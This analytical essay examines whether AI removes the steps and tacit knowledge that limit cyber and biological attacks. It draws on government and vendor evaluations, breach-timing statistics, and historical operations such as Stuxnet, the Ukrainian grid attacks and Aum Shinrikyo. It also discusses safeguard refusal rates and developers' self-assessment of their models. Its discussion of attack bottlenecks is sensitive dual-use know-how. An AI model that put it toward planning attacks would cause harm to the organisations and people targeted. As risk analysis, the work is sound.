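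In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

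A week later, on the day AISI published its results, the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes its main judgements. The NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards. It told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

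The post therefore supports a limited version of the case. According to the NCSC, AI has made it easier to break into weakly defended organisations and may soon do so on a large scale, but the agency did not forecast a catastrophe.

### Putting tacit knowledge into words

Removing friction would be more serious in biology than in software, because defenders cannot patch biology the way they patch software. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue most directly that AI is doing this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. They say that safety assessments create a false sense of security because they lean too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate tests.

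Their argument starts with past cases, including a Norwegian extremist who did the complex chemical work needed to build a bomb, and with earlier efforts to write down laboratory work that people had thought hard to convey. From these they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that language models can describe each item in words. They then report conversations with three models from 2024 and judge that the models gave accurate guidance on a test case in virology. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user.

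The dispute with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others who see tacit knowledge as a barrier is partly about what "tacit" means. Brent and McKelvey's argument is weak for skill that comes only with practice, but strong for know-how that could be written down but hasn't been. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise expects AI to replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience, and considers lower barriers the most immediate risk of biological misuse.

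The conversations contain accurate instructions, but they do not show whether a novice could follow them, notice a mistake and recover from it. The bomb-maker's success with chemicals also may not carry over to living organisms. Still, his case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without the training that experts consider necessary, which is a reason not to treat the barrier as absolute.

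Developers have added safeguards without waiting for this dispute to end. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. As its models approached that level in June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded testing, and it cited this as the precedent for its treatment of Astra. OpenAI accepts that a harm that has never happened may still call for significant safeguards, because experience is a poor guide to it. Proof could come only after an attack, and an attack with a contagious agent might be impossible to contain.

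Better tests may not settle the matter soon. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) reports that experts complain that testing of advanced models lags behind their development, and that the role of tacit knowledge makes biological risk especially hard to measure. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable for a developer to add safeguards as a precaution even if the barrier probably still exists, so the decision to add them is weak evidence that the barrier is gone.

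### From tests to attacks

The case holds only if gains on single steps carry over to whole attacks, test conditions resemble real targets, and attackers can get the capability.

The main objection to the first argument is that one difficult stage can hold up an attack however much the others improve. Irregular, a security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, found signs both that gains on single tasks carry over to whole operations and that one stage can lag behind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time in two of three categories of single tasks and averaged 59 per cent on multi-stage scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 94 and 85 per cent in those two categories and averaged 27 per cent on the scenarios. Modest gains on single tasks therefore went with a doubling of success on whole operations, much as one would expect when the success rates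 of many steps multiply. In the third category, evasion, both models scored about 52 per cent, so evasion could become the bottleneck against a victim who is watching for attacks.

The usual objection to the second premise is that AISI's test had no such victim. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as Thesis9 explains. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the word "hardened", which seems to cover different standards. OpenAI and AISI both credit the Astra models with success against hardened targets, while Irregular reports that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to fully hardened ones. Defenders of the premise can answer that attackers choose their victims, and that plenty of real networks are more weakly defended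 than the test network. This answer is good for ordinary crime but weaker for attacks on the military and industrial systems that worry OpenAI most.

OpenAI keeps the most permissive version of its models for approved security users. In OpenAI's tests, the released version of Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for Sol. AISI ran its tests with the safeguards switched off. Most attackers today can therefore get less from a model than testers can in a laboratory.

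This gap may close within the short horizon. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, trail the best models by four to six months, according to AISI's reporting. The NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes "a capability class that is likely to diffuse" rather than a single model that somebody could contain. The NCSC has also found attackers using cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A delay of some months still helps if defenders use it to find and fix their own flaws with the better models. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues, in the post that Martin covered in September, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

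Another difficulty is that developers judge their own models. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a model, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Bias could push the capability rating up or down, because a Critical rating takes time and money to deal with but also advertises a powerful product. OpenAI has a clearer incentive to judge its safeguards adequate, since finding them inadequate would stop a release. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and it declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating.

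AISI gave outside support to the capability rating three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. It tested the models with their safeguards off, so its results don't show whether OpenAI is right that the safeguards work. Anthropic's study has had even less outside scrutiny. The company chose the accounts, designed the score and applied it to misuse of its own product.

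## The case that friction decides who can attack, and not how much harm is possible

A series of steps that stops a beginner may only slow down a trained team. Some people who study misuse conclude that friction mainly determines who can attack. On this view, friction will keep stopping most people without relevant skills, but it does much less to stop states, organised groups and scientists who already have most of what an attack requires. The risk over the next few years would then depend on how AI changes what these more capable actors do, and tests on beginners are a poor guide to that.

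### Long chains favour the skilled

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) give the reasoning behind this view in *Who Should We Fear More*, which models a biological attack as a series of independent steps. They assumed that a few actors are very powerful and most are weak, and that an actor's chance of completing a step rises with its power. When an attack requires many steps, its likely source is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

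An example with invented numbers illustrates how the number of steps affects who is likely to succeed. Suppose that one expert completes each step 90 per cent of the time, and that each of 1,000 beginners does so half the time. In a chain of 20 steps, the expert finishes 12 per cent of the time, while the chance that even one beginner finishes is about 0.1 per cent. In a chain of five steps, the expert finishes 59 per cent of the time, and on average about 31 of the beginners finish too. The beginners are the more likely source of an attack when the chain has 11 steps or fewer.

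Sandberg and Nelson's model therefore supports focusing on capable actors only while attackers must complete many steps themselves. If AI takes over enough of the steps, everyone has fewer left to complete, and most of the danger comes from the many people who could not have attacked before.

### Experts before beginners

Critics recently made this argument in response to a laboratory trial published in 2026, which they said had tested the wrong people. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that Active Site followed beginners through 156 hours of laboratory work, and that AI made no significant difference to how many completed the main tasks.

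The critics reason that experts know what to ask a model and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they benefit from each improvement before beginners do. By the time a beginner can complete difficult laboratory work with AI, people with some training will have had useful help for much longer. A developer that waited for beginners to succeed before adding safeguards would add them too late. The critics also point out that past attackers were often not beginners. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with that background may need help with only one or two steps.

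The claim that experts get uplift first is easier to defend than the claim that their uplift matters more. Experts start closer to success, so a small improvement may be enough even if beginners gain more. Whether their uplift matters more depends on whether one measures relative or absolute gains. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect states and similarly equipped groups to gain less in relative terms, because they are already capable, but think that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. If AI raised a beginner's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, it would quadruple the chance but add only three successes per 1,000 attempts. Raising a skilled team's chance from 40 to 50 per cent would add 100.

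"Expert" also covers people whom AI would help in different ways. Chan and colleagues think someone with university-level biology may gain more than a complete beginner, and that scientists from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, where they have room to improve. Virologists correctly answered only 22.1 per cent of difficult troubleshooting questions in their own areas. An organised group can combine its members' skills and equipment to act on a model's output. An insider at a laboratory may already have legitimate access, which makes safeguards on the model less useful.

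Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the 2020 model, think that AI companies and the researchers around them are "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and have examined states and terrorist groups too little. Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Familiar weaknesses, faster

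Britain's NCSC has described the cyber threat in a similar way, though it does not claim that friction will keep beginners out. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, forecast AI's effect over two years by attackers' skill and by stage of attack. It rated the effect as minimal, moderate uplift, uplift or significant uplift.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
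|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

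The least skilled attackers had the most to gain from AI at several stages of an attack, but nothing to gain when moving through a network. AI would therefore help more of them get into networks without helping them reach the machines that matter. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the agency still thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. It expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones.

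In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Launching the review in November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the review noted that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had patches. Skilled attackers also carry out most of the attacks where the potential harm is greatest. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile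 states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

But Horne's point is about methods, and newcomers can use familiar methods too. The NCSC's earlier forecasts about who would benefit also look outdated. Models have since completed a full attack chain in a test network without human help, including the movement between machines that the 2024 forecast expected AI to help with least. If they can do the same in real networks, attackers will need much less skill than the agency expected in 2025.

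### More attacks and larger attacks

Horne forecast more incidents, which is different from forecasting a larger worst incident. Murray and colleagues calculated volume uplift by dividing the total number of attempted attacks with AI by the total without it, where each total is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes. They found no simple equation for target uplift, the move to larger victims. AI didn't always increase volume in their models, where the most capable attackers carried out fewer espionage attacks with AI than without it.

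Whether more attacks make a catastrophe more likely depends on whom the extra attacks hit. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of at least one such attack that year is about 1 per cent. With ten times as many attacks on the same mix of victims, the chance rises to 9.5 per cent. But if all 90,000 extra attacks hit organisations too small to suffer or cause that much damage, the chance stays at 1 per cent, although the total cost of cybercrime may rise a great deal. The chance would also reach 9.5 per cent if the number of attacks stayed the same but AI made each one ten times as likely to be catastrophic.

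A large increase in ordinary ransomware is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is near. It would be stronger evidence if the victims were also getting larger, or if single attacks were disrupting many organisations at once. A single attack can do that when thousands of organisations depend on the same software or supplier, and, as with NotPetya, this can happen without a large increase in the number of attacks.

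The distinction matters less in biology, where attacks are rare and one successful release of a contagious agent could be catastrophic. Even there, a completed attack need not be catastrophic. The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, fewer than half the casualties that California's law requires for a catastrophe.

### Objections

Few people are capable of such an attack, and few of those want to kill on a large scale. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million has 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would be among its 200,000 biology PhDs. For the PhDs to pose as much total risk as everyone else, each would-be attacker among them would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed. In the earlier example, the expert was more than 100,000 times as likely as a beginner to finish 20 steps, but only 19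 times as likely to finish five. The strength of this objection depends on how many difficult steps AI leaves.

Whether beginners are the larger worry also depends on motive. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If that is right, beginners are the larger worry in the long run, and measures that obstruct people with few resources, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, become more valuable.

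Many capable attackers also have reasons to hold back. States risk retaliation, and criminals who want a ransom have little to gain from mass casualties. But deterrence works best when the victim can identify the attacker, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could hide the clues investigators use, such as malware and tools that repeat attackers reuse. Fear of retaliation may do little to restrain a terrorist group, and it does not stop an operation from getting out of control, as NotPetya did.

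AI may not help the most capable attackers much, at least in cyberspace. Anterola and colleagues assumed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would give little uplift to state-level operations, because these depend on rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent. They did not measure that uplift, and the model is older than GPT-6 Astra. Their reasoning does imply that evidence of expert uplift would have to show that AI helps with the work that still limits skilled teams.

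Biology has little such evidence, and no published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts. Experts are harder to recruit than beginners and harder to compare with each other, since a researcher with three years' experience and a professor with twenty both count as experts. A trial could instead compare each expert with themselves, by giving them two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and having half the group use AI first.

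Developers do consult experts, but mostly about plans and advice. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, the median expert gave that model 2 out of 4 for uplift, a rating labelled "force multiplier", and none gave it the top score. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs for a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos 5.1, did not reach that threshold. Neither result measures how much more often, or how much faster, a skilled team would finish a chain of known steps with a model's help.

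Studies still often test beginners. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compared how much the company's model and an existing one helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a virus. It concluded that neither gave material help, but the sample was so small that one outlier affected what it could conclude. Until someone runs comparable trials with experts, the claim that experts benefit first rests mainly on plausible reasoning.

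AI may also create capable attackers by getting beginners started. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. Doing well on these tasks is far from completing laboratory work, but early success may encourage someone to keep learning or to look for skilled partners. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues expect AI to lead less skilled people to attempt elite intrusions, where most will fail. They add that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on the number of attackers. If so, it would matter much less whether an attacker is an expert or a beginner.

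### Where the three positions part

The three positions agree that AI helps attackers with some steps. They differ on five points, each of which evidence could help to settle:

- **How long the stages really take.** Friction protects the public best if the slow stages are ones that AI cannot shorten. If skilled attackers already get through those stages quickly, friction mainly holds back everyone else.
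- **Whether help on steps becomes help on chains.** Those who expect AI to remove friction think that gains on separate steps will multiply into finished attacks. Those who trust friction expect one hard stage to absorb most of the gain. If friction mainly selects attackers, the answer should differ between beginners and experts.
- **Whether agents need people at all.** An agent that could complete a chain against a real, defended target would make human skill much less of a limit, and the case for watching mainly experts would weaken with it.
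- **What has happened outside the laboratory.** More attacks by established groups using familiar methods would fit the NCSC's reading. Newcomers completing attacks that once required a skilled team would be better evidence that AI is removing the friction, while repeated failures at the same late stage would suggest that a bottleneck remains.
- **How risk models should count the steps.** A model that multiplies average success rates can hide a small group that nearly always succeeds. One that treats skill as fixed can miss beginners who improve, and one that counts only completed attacks leaves out the difference between a costly incident and a catastrophe.

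## How long the stages take in ordinary breaches and destructive operations

A criminal who breaks into a company's network can often steal its data within hours or days. The best-documented attempts to wreck machinery or kill large numbers of people took months or years. This difference would be strong evidence that the many steps of an attack protect the public from the worst attacks if the attackers had needed all that time, but some were being careful and others were waiting for the right moment.

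### Timing data from ordinary breaches

Most public timing data comes from three companies that investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the Google-owned company carried out in 2025. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) summarises what the company's threat researchers saw in 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases that Unit 42, the company's investigation team, handled. These companies see more intrusions than almost anyone else, but they also sell protection against fast attackers and gain when customers worry about speed.

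| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, median (Mandiant) | Intruder's entry | Detection | 11 days (2024) | 14 days; 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers |
| Hand-off time, median (Mandiant) | First criminal group's entry | Second group has access | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Time to exploit, mean (Mandiant) | Release of a patch | First exploitation of the flaw | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (estimate) |
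| Breakout time, mean, criminals only (CrowdStrike) | First foothold | Movement to another machine | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes |
| Time to data theft, fastest quarter (Palo Alto Networks) | Intruder's entry | Confirmed theft | 285 minutes (2024) | 72 minutes |

Dwell time depends mostly on the defenders and has little to do with how hard the attack was. Thieves who copy what they want in an hour can have a dwell time of three weeks if nobody looks at the logs. Sometimes attackers end the dwell time themselves by revealing the break-in. Mandiant found that victims first heard of it from the criminals in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, organisations that detected the intruder themselves took about nine days, against a median of 25 days where an outsider raised the alarm.

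Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities and want to keep them. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups it observed in 2025, twice their share the year before. A change in the mix of cases can move the median even if every kind of attacker works at the same pace, so the rise does not mean that attackers slowed down. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that the median has fallen steeply since 2015, when it was 146 days. Better detection and ransomware gangs that announce themselves probably explain more of that fall than faster attackers do.

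For an attack that takes months to prepare, the 122-day median matters more than the overall one. Suppose an intruder needs 180 days inside a network and the chance of detection is the same every day. The intruder would stay unnoticed that long in about one in 7,400 attempts if the median dwell time were 14 days, and in 36 per cent of attempts if it were 122 days. Even 36 per cent may be too low, because the statistics leave out intrusions that nobody detects. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving one espionage backdoor. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so they cannot find out how an intruder who stayed that long got in.

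### What the fast figures measure

The hand-off time, the most dramatic figure in the table, fell from eight hours to 22 seconds because criminals cut out a sale, not because they worked faster. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and pass the access to another group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. They used to advertise the access for sale, which took hours or more. Now they often install the second group's software during the initial infection, so that group has access almost at once.

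The second group may not start work straight away either. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, its first hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the infection. Only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved this division of labour, up from 4 per cent in 2022. Mandiant attributes the increase to closer cooperation between criminals, which shows that attackers can remove friction by reorganising, without new technology, so the increase is not evidence of AI's effect.

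The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in the latest figure. It is negative because attackers often use a flaw before its maker has released a patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation now routinely precedes the patch, but the mean alone cannot establish that. The mean would also be minus seven days if attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The measure also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited, and the time attackers spent looking for the ones they used. A group might work for a year to find a flaw and still lower the average by using it a month before the patch.

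The average breakout time includes only intruders who reached a second machine, so it leaves out those who got stuck or whom defenders removed first. CrowdStrike's fastest case took 27 seconds. A person could hardly respond to an alert that quickly, let alone investigate it, so defenders who rely on breakout time as their window need automatic responses.

In Palo Alto's data, the fastest attackers reached data theft sooner in 2025 than in 2024, but the typical attacker's speed did not noticeably change. The time within which the fastest quarter of cases reached data theft fell from 285 minutes to 72, roughly a fourfold speed-up, but the cases near that boundary can move it a long way. In 2024, 19 per cent of cases already reached data theft within an hour, so at most six more in every hundred had to become quicker for the boundary to fall to 72 minutes. In 2025, the share within an hour was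 22 per cent. The median was about two days in the company's reports for both years.

### AI's part in the speed-up

The vendors disagree about how much of this to credit to AI. Palo Alto Networks' announcement of Unit 42's findings, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), lists the 72-minute figure under the claim that AI is speeding up attacks. But the full report describes attackers as early in their adoption of AI, and says that much of their use of it happens on their own systems, where investigators cannot see it. Its evidence from real cases consists of details such as ransomware scripts with unusually thorough comments, which suggest that a model wrote them. Unit 42 also simulated an AI-assisted attack that took 25 minutes to reach the point of data theft. Neither the case evidence nor the simulation measures how much time AI saved the attackers in the 2025 cases.

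Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. CrowdStrike's August threat-hunting report (2026) looked at flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack. In the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed of these flaws came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten this interval further but says the trend predates the most advanced models.

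Comparisons with 2026 are also becoming harder because CrowdStrike, which used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, added automated attacks in its August report. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that intrusions rose by about 4 per cent on this wider count, which is not directly comparable with the 27 per cent rise the year before.

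The 2025 data may already be out of date. In September 2026, a CrowdStrike executive still cited the 29-minute average but also described whole intrusions that AI agents had carried out in minutes (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). That month, Google described attackers who had used agents to steal credentials in under six hours (Riley, 2026, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*). By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a shift towards autonomous attacks. These are individual cases and vendors' impressions, and nobody has yet calculated new averages from them.

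A more basic problem is that the data leaves out failed attempts. Unit 42's cases had all become serious enough for the victim to call for help. If 1,000 groups tried to break into a company and only ten got far enough to trigger an investigation, the published times would describe only those ten. Timing also starts at entry or later, so it excludes the weeks or months an attacker may have spent choosing targets, recruiting people and preparing software. The data therefore shows that an attack can be very fast once it is going well, but not how often that happens.

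### Destructive cyber operations

Someone who wants to damage industrial equipment has to complete stages that a data thief can skip. Maschmeyer told The Markup that to attack a power grid, attackers have to get in, reach the industrial control systems, which usually takes months, and then find a weakness in those particular systems.

| Operation | Known time before the main effect | People identified | Result |
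|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran | At least four years | Five to ten core developers for one version, plus others | Damage to about 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 19 months, about six of them inside the power companies | Six officers charged over all three Sandworm operations in the table | About 225,000 customers lost power for a few hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | 31 months from the same first campaign | As above | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
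| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | About three years | One man charged, with unnamed others | Two safe shutdowns of a plant |
| NotPetya, 2017 | At least ten weeks | As for the grid attacks | More than $10 billion in damage worldwide |

According to a University of Washington account, Sandworm, the Russian group behind both grid attacks and NotPetya, began its first campaign with deceptive emails and reconnaissance as early as May 2014. The group probably had a foothold in the power companies about six months before the December 2015 blackout, and used the time to collect passwords and explore the control centres' networks. During the attack, the attackers operated the controls by hand.

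For the second attack, a year later, Sandworm had software that could operate grid equipment automatically. The extra preparation achieved less than the group wanted. Computerworld, citing an analysis by a researcher at the security company Dragos, reported that a configuration error in the software kept the attack from being far more devastating. Without the error, the attack might have burned power lines or blown up transformers. An attacker can therefore complete every earlier stage and still lose most of the effect at the last one, which even a state-backed group with years of practice had little opportunity to rehearse.

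Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. The security company Symantec found signs that it was in development as early as November 2005 and that a version was in use by November 2007. Most of the known damage came in 2009 and early 2010. Symantec estimated that one later version took five to ten core developers about six months, without counting managers and testers. That is 2.5 to 5 person-years, far less than the whole operation must have required. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the two governments also had to learn how the plant operated and test the weapon on centrifuges of the same type. The damage had to look like an accident because they wanted the Iranians to blame faulty parts or their own engineers.

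The Triton malware targeted the system that shuts down a Saudi petrochemical plant when conditions become dangerous. Disabling that system could let an accident turn into an explosion or a release of poisonous gas. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2019 that the intruders had probably been in the company's network since 2014. The security company FireEye found that the group spent almost a year inside before it reached the computer that controlled the safety system, and that it prioritized staying hidden. A flaw in the malware then caused the plant to shut down safely in June 2017 and again in August, when investigators discovered the intrusion. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

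NotPetya took much less time. The security company ESET found that Sandworm had inserted a hidden entry point into updates of a Ukrainian accounting program by mid-April 2017, about ten weeks before it released the destructive software. The group must have broken into the program's maker before that, so the whole operation took longer than ten weeks. But Sandworm did not have to study each victim, because the updates carried its software into thousands of organisations and the software then spread by itself. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe.

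The least precise operation in the table was the quickest and did by far the most damage, as Maschmeyer's trilemma would predict. The attacks that took years were meant to cause a specific physical effect at a specific site, so their preparation times are weak evidence of how long it would take to cause indiscriminate damage.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best evidence on how long a private group needs to develop chemical and biological weapons comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose members attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in March 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed both of its programmes, partly from interviews with former members in prison.

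The sect had advantages that few terrorist groups share. It had around 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained scientists, and it owned businesses and land. Its chemical programme cost about $30 million, according to a commonly cited estimate. Its status as a registered religious organisation gave it some protection from official scrutiny, and the police were slow to investigate it even after members had committed murders.

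Aum's biological programme ran on and off from 1990 to 1995. The group tried several times to release biological agents, but none of these attempts caused a known death. Its chemical programme started in earnest in 1993, and about a year later, in June 1994, Aum killed eight people in a nerve-gas attack in Matsumoto. The Tokyo subway attack killed at least 13 people and severely injured about 50 more, enough to cross California's casualty threshold. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the biological programme failed, that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack alone suggests, and that terrorists who want to kill many people will probably find chemical weapons easier to obtain than biological ones.

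Much of the trouble was organisational. The sect's strict hierarchy let its leader, Shoko Asahara, start expensive projects quickly and give them whatever they needed. It also made honest assessment difficult, because subordinates had reason to report progress and go along with bad ideas. Asahara gave important work to a small circle of trusted followers who were not always the best qualified. The sect also spread its effort across many other weapons projects, including an attempt to manufacture rifles. Repeated accidents in both programmes did not persuade anyone to stop.

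Aum also built a plant to make nerve gas in large quantities, but it never worked as planned. Danzig and colleagues found that even occasional police action, or the fear of it, badly disrupted the programmes. In January 1995 a newspaper report linked the sect to traces of nerve gas, and its members destroyed most of their stock. When they learned in March that a police raid was coming, they prepared the subway attack in a few days. The attack still harmed people, but the haste made it much less deadly than it might have been.

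This history fits the argument that tacit knowledge and teamwork are serious obstacles in biology, but it also suggests that such friction doesn't make a group's failure predictable. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. Aum killed people with chemical weapons in 1994, though anyone judging it a year earlier by its three years of failure with biological weapons might reasonably have dismissed it.

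Aum is also only one case. A more competent group might have avoided its mistakes, and a typical group would have had far less money and less freedom from the police. The failure of Aum's biological programme does not show which mistakes an AI adviser could have corrected. It might have pointed out technical errors that subordinates missed or were afraid to mention, but Asahara could still have ignored it.

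### Two kinds of attack

The median Unit 42 case took two days from entry to data theft, while Sandworm spent about six months inside the Ukrainian power companies, roughly 90 times as long. Much of the difference comes from the choice of target. A criminal can try hundreds of organisations, concentrate on those with an obvious weakness and reuse methods that worked on the last victim. Sandworm had to get into particular companies and learn how to operate their equipment. Most of what it did in the first months resembled ordinary intrusion, and the slow part was work a criminal does not need to do.

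Ordinary methods can nevertheless cause very large losses. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the American health system. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the criminals deployed ransomware nine days after entering the network. Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the country had trouble getting paid, and UnitedHealth put its own costs for the year at about $3 billion. Part of that was lost business, which might not count as damage to property under California's law. Still, the attack moved at the pace of an ordinary breach and reached the scale of a catastrophe because so many other organisations depended on Change Healthcare.

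No comparably fast case exists for biological weapons. Aum tried again after failures, but each attempt took months of work by the few people able to do it, and the sect learned little from releases that had no visible effect.

### Necessity, caution or lack of hurry

A long preparation protects the public only if an attacker in a hurry would fail. Historical durations are elapsed times, which include holidays, other projects and waiting for orders. Sandworm, for example, was running several operations at once between 2014 and 2017. Suppose a 19-month operation consisted of six months of studying the target, three months of building software and ten months of waiting. The attackers could have finished in nine months without any new technology. If AI then halved the time for study and building, they would need four and a half. Treating 19 months as the minimum would overstate the time needed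 by a factor of more than four, and more than half of that error would come from the waiting time rather than from AI.

Caution is harder to classify, because some of it is necessary. Attackers must stay hidden at least until the attack takes effect, as Maschmeyer notes in Lawfare, but how slowly they have to move depends on how closely the victim is watching. At the Saudi plant, staff investigated the first shutdown without finding the intruders, who stayed for another two months and might well have been able to move faster without being caught. Stuxnet's designers needed secrecy for longer than most attackers do, because they wanted the damage to continue for years without the Iranians realising it was sabotage. An attacker who wanted a single spectacular effect would not have needed most of that caution.

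Aum was slow for different reasons. Asahara was impatient, and the sect used its weapons as soon as it thought they were ready, and sometimes sooner. Its five years of biological work are therefore the best example here of a delay caused by real difficulty, although poor management added to it. Its chemical programme took only about a year to produce a lethal attack.

Attackers also get faster with practice. Sandworm attacked the Ukrainian grid again in October 2022 (Proska, Wolfram et al., 2023, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*). The industrial part of that attack may have taken as little as two months to develop, according to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike*. The group used simpler, more general tools than in its earlier attacks, which probably saved time and money. It may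 also have been ready three weeks before it struck, and apparently waited so that the blackout would coincide with Russian missile strikes. Some of the long preparation before 2015 was therefore spent learning how to attack a power grid, which Sandworm didn't have to repeat. A new group would still have to learn this, unless AI could supply much of that knowledge.

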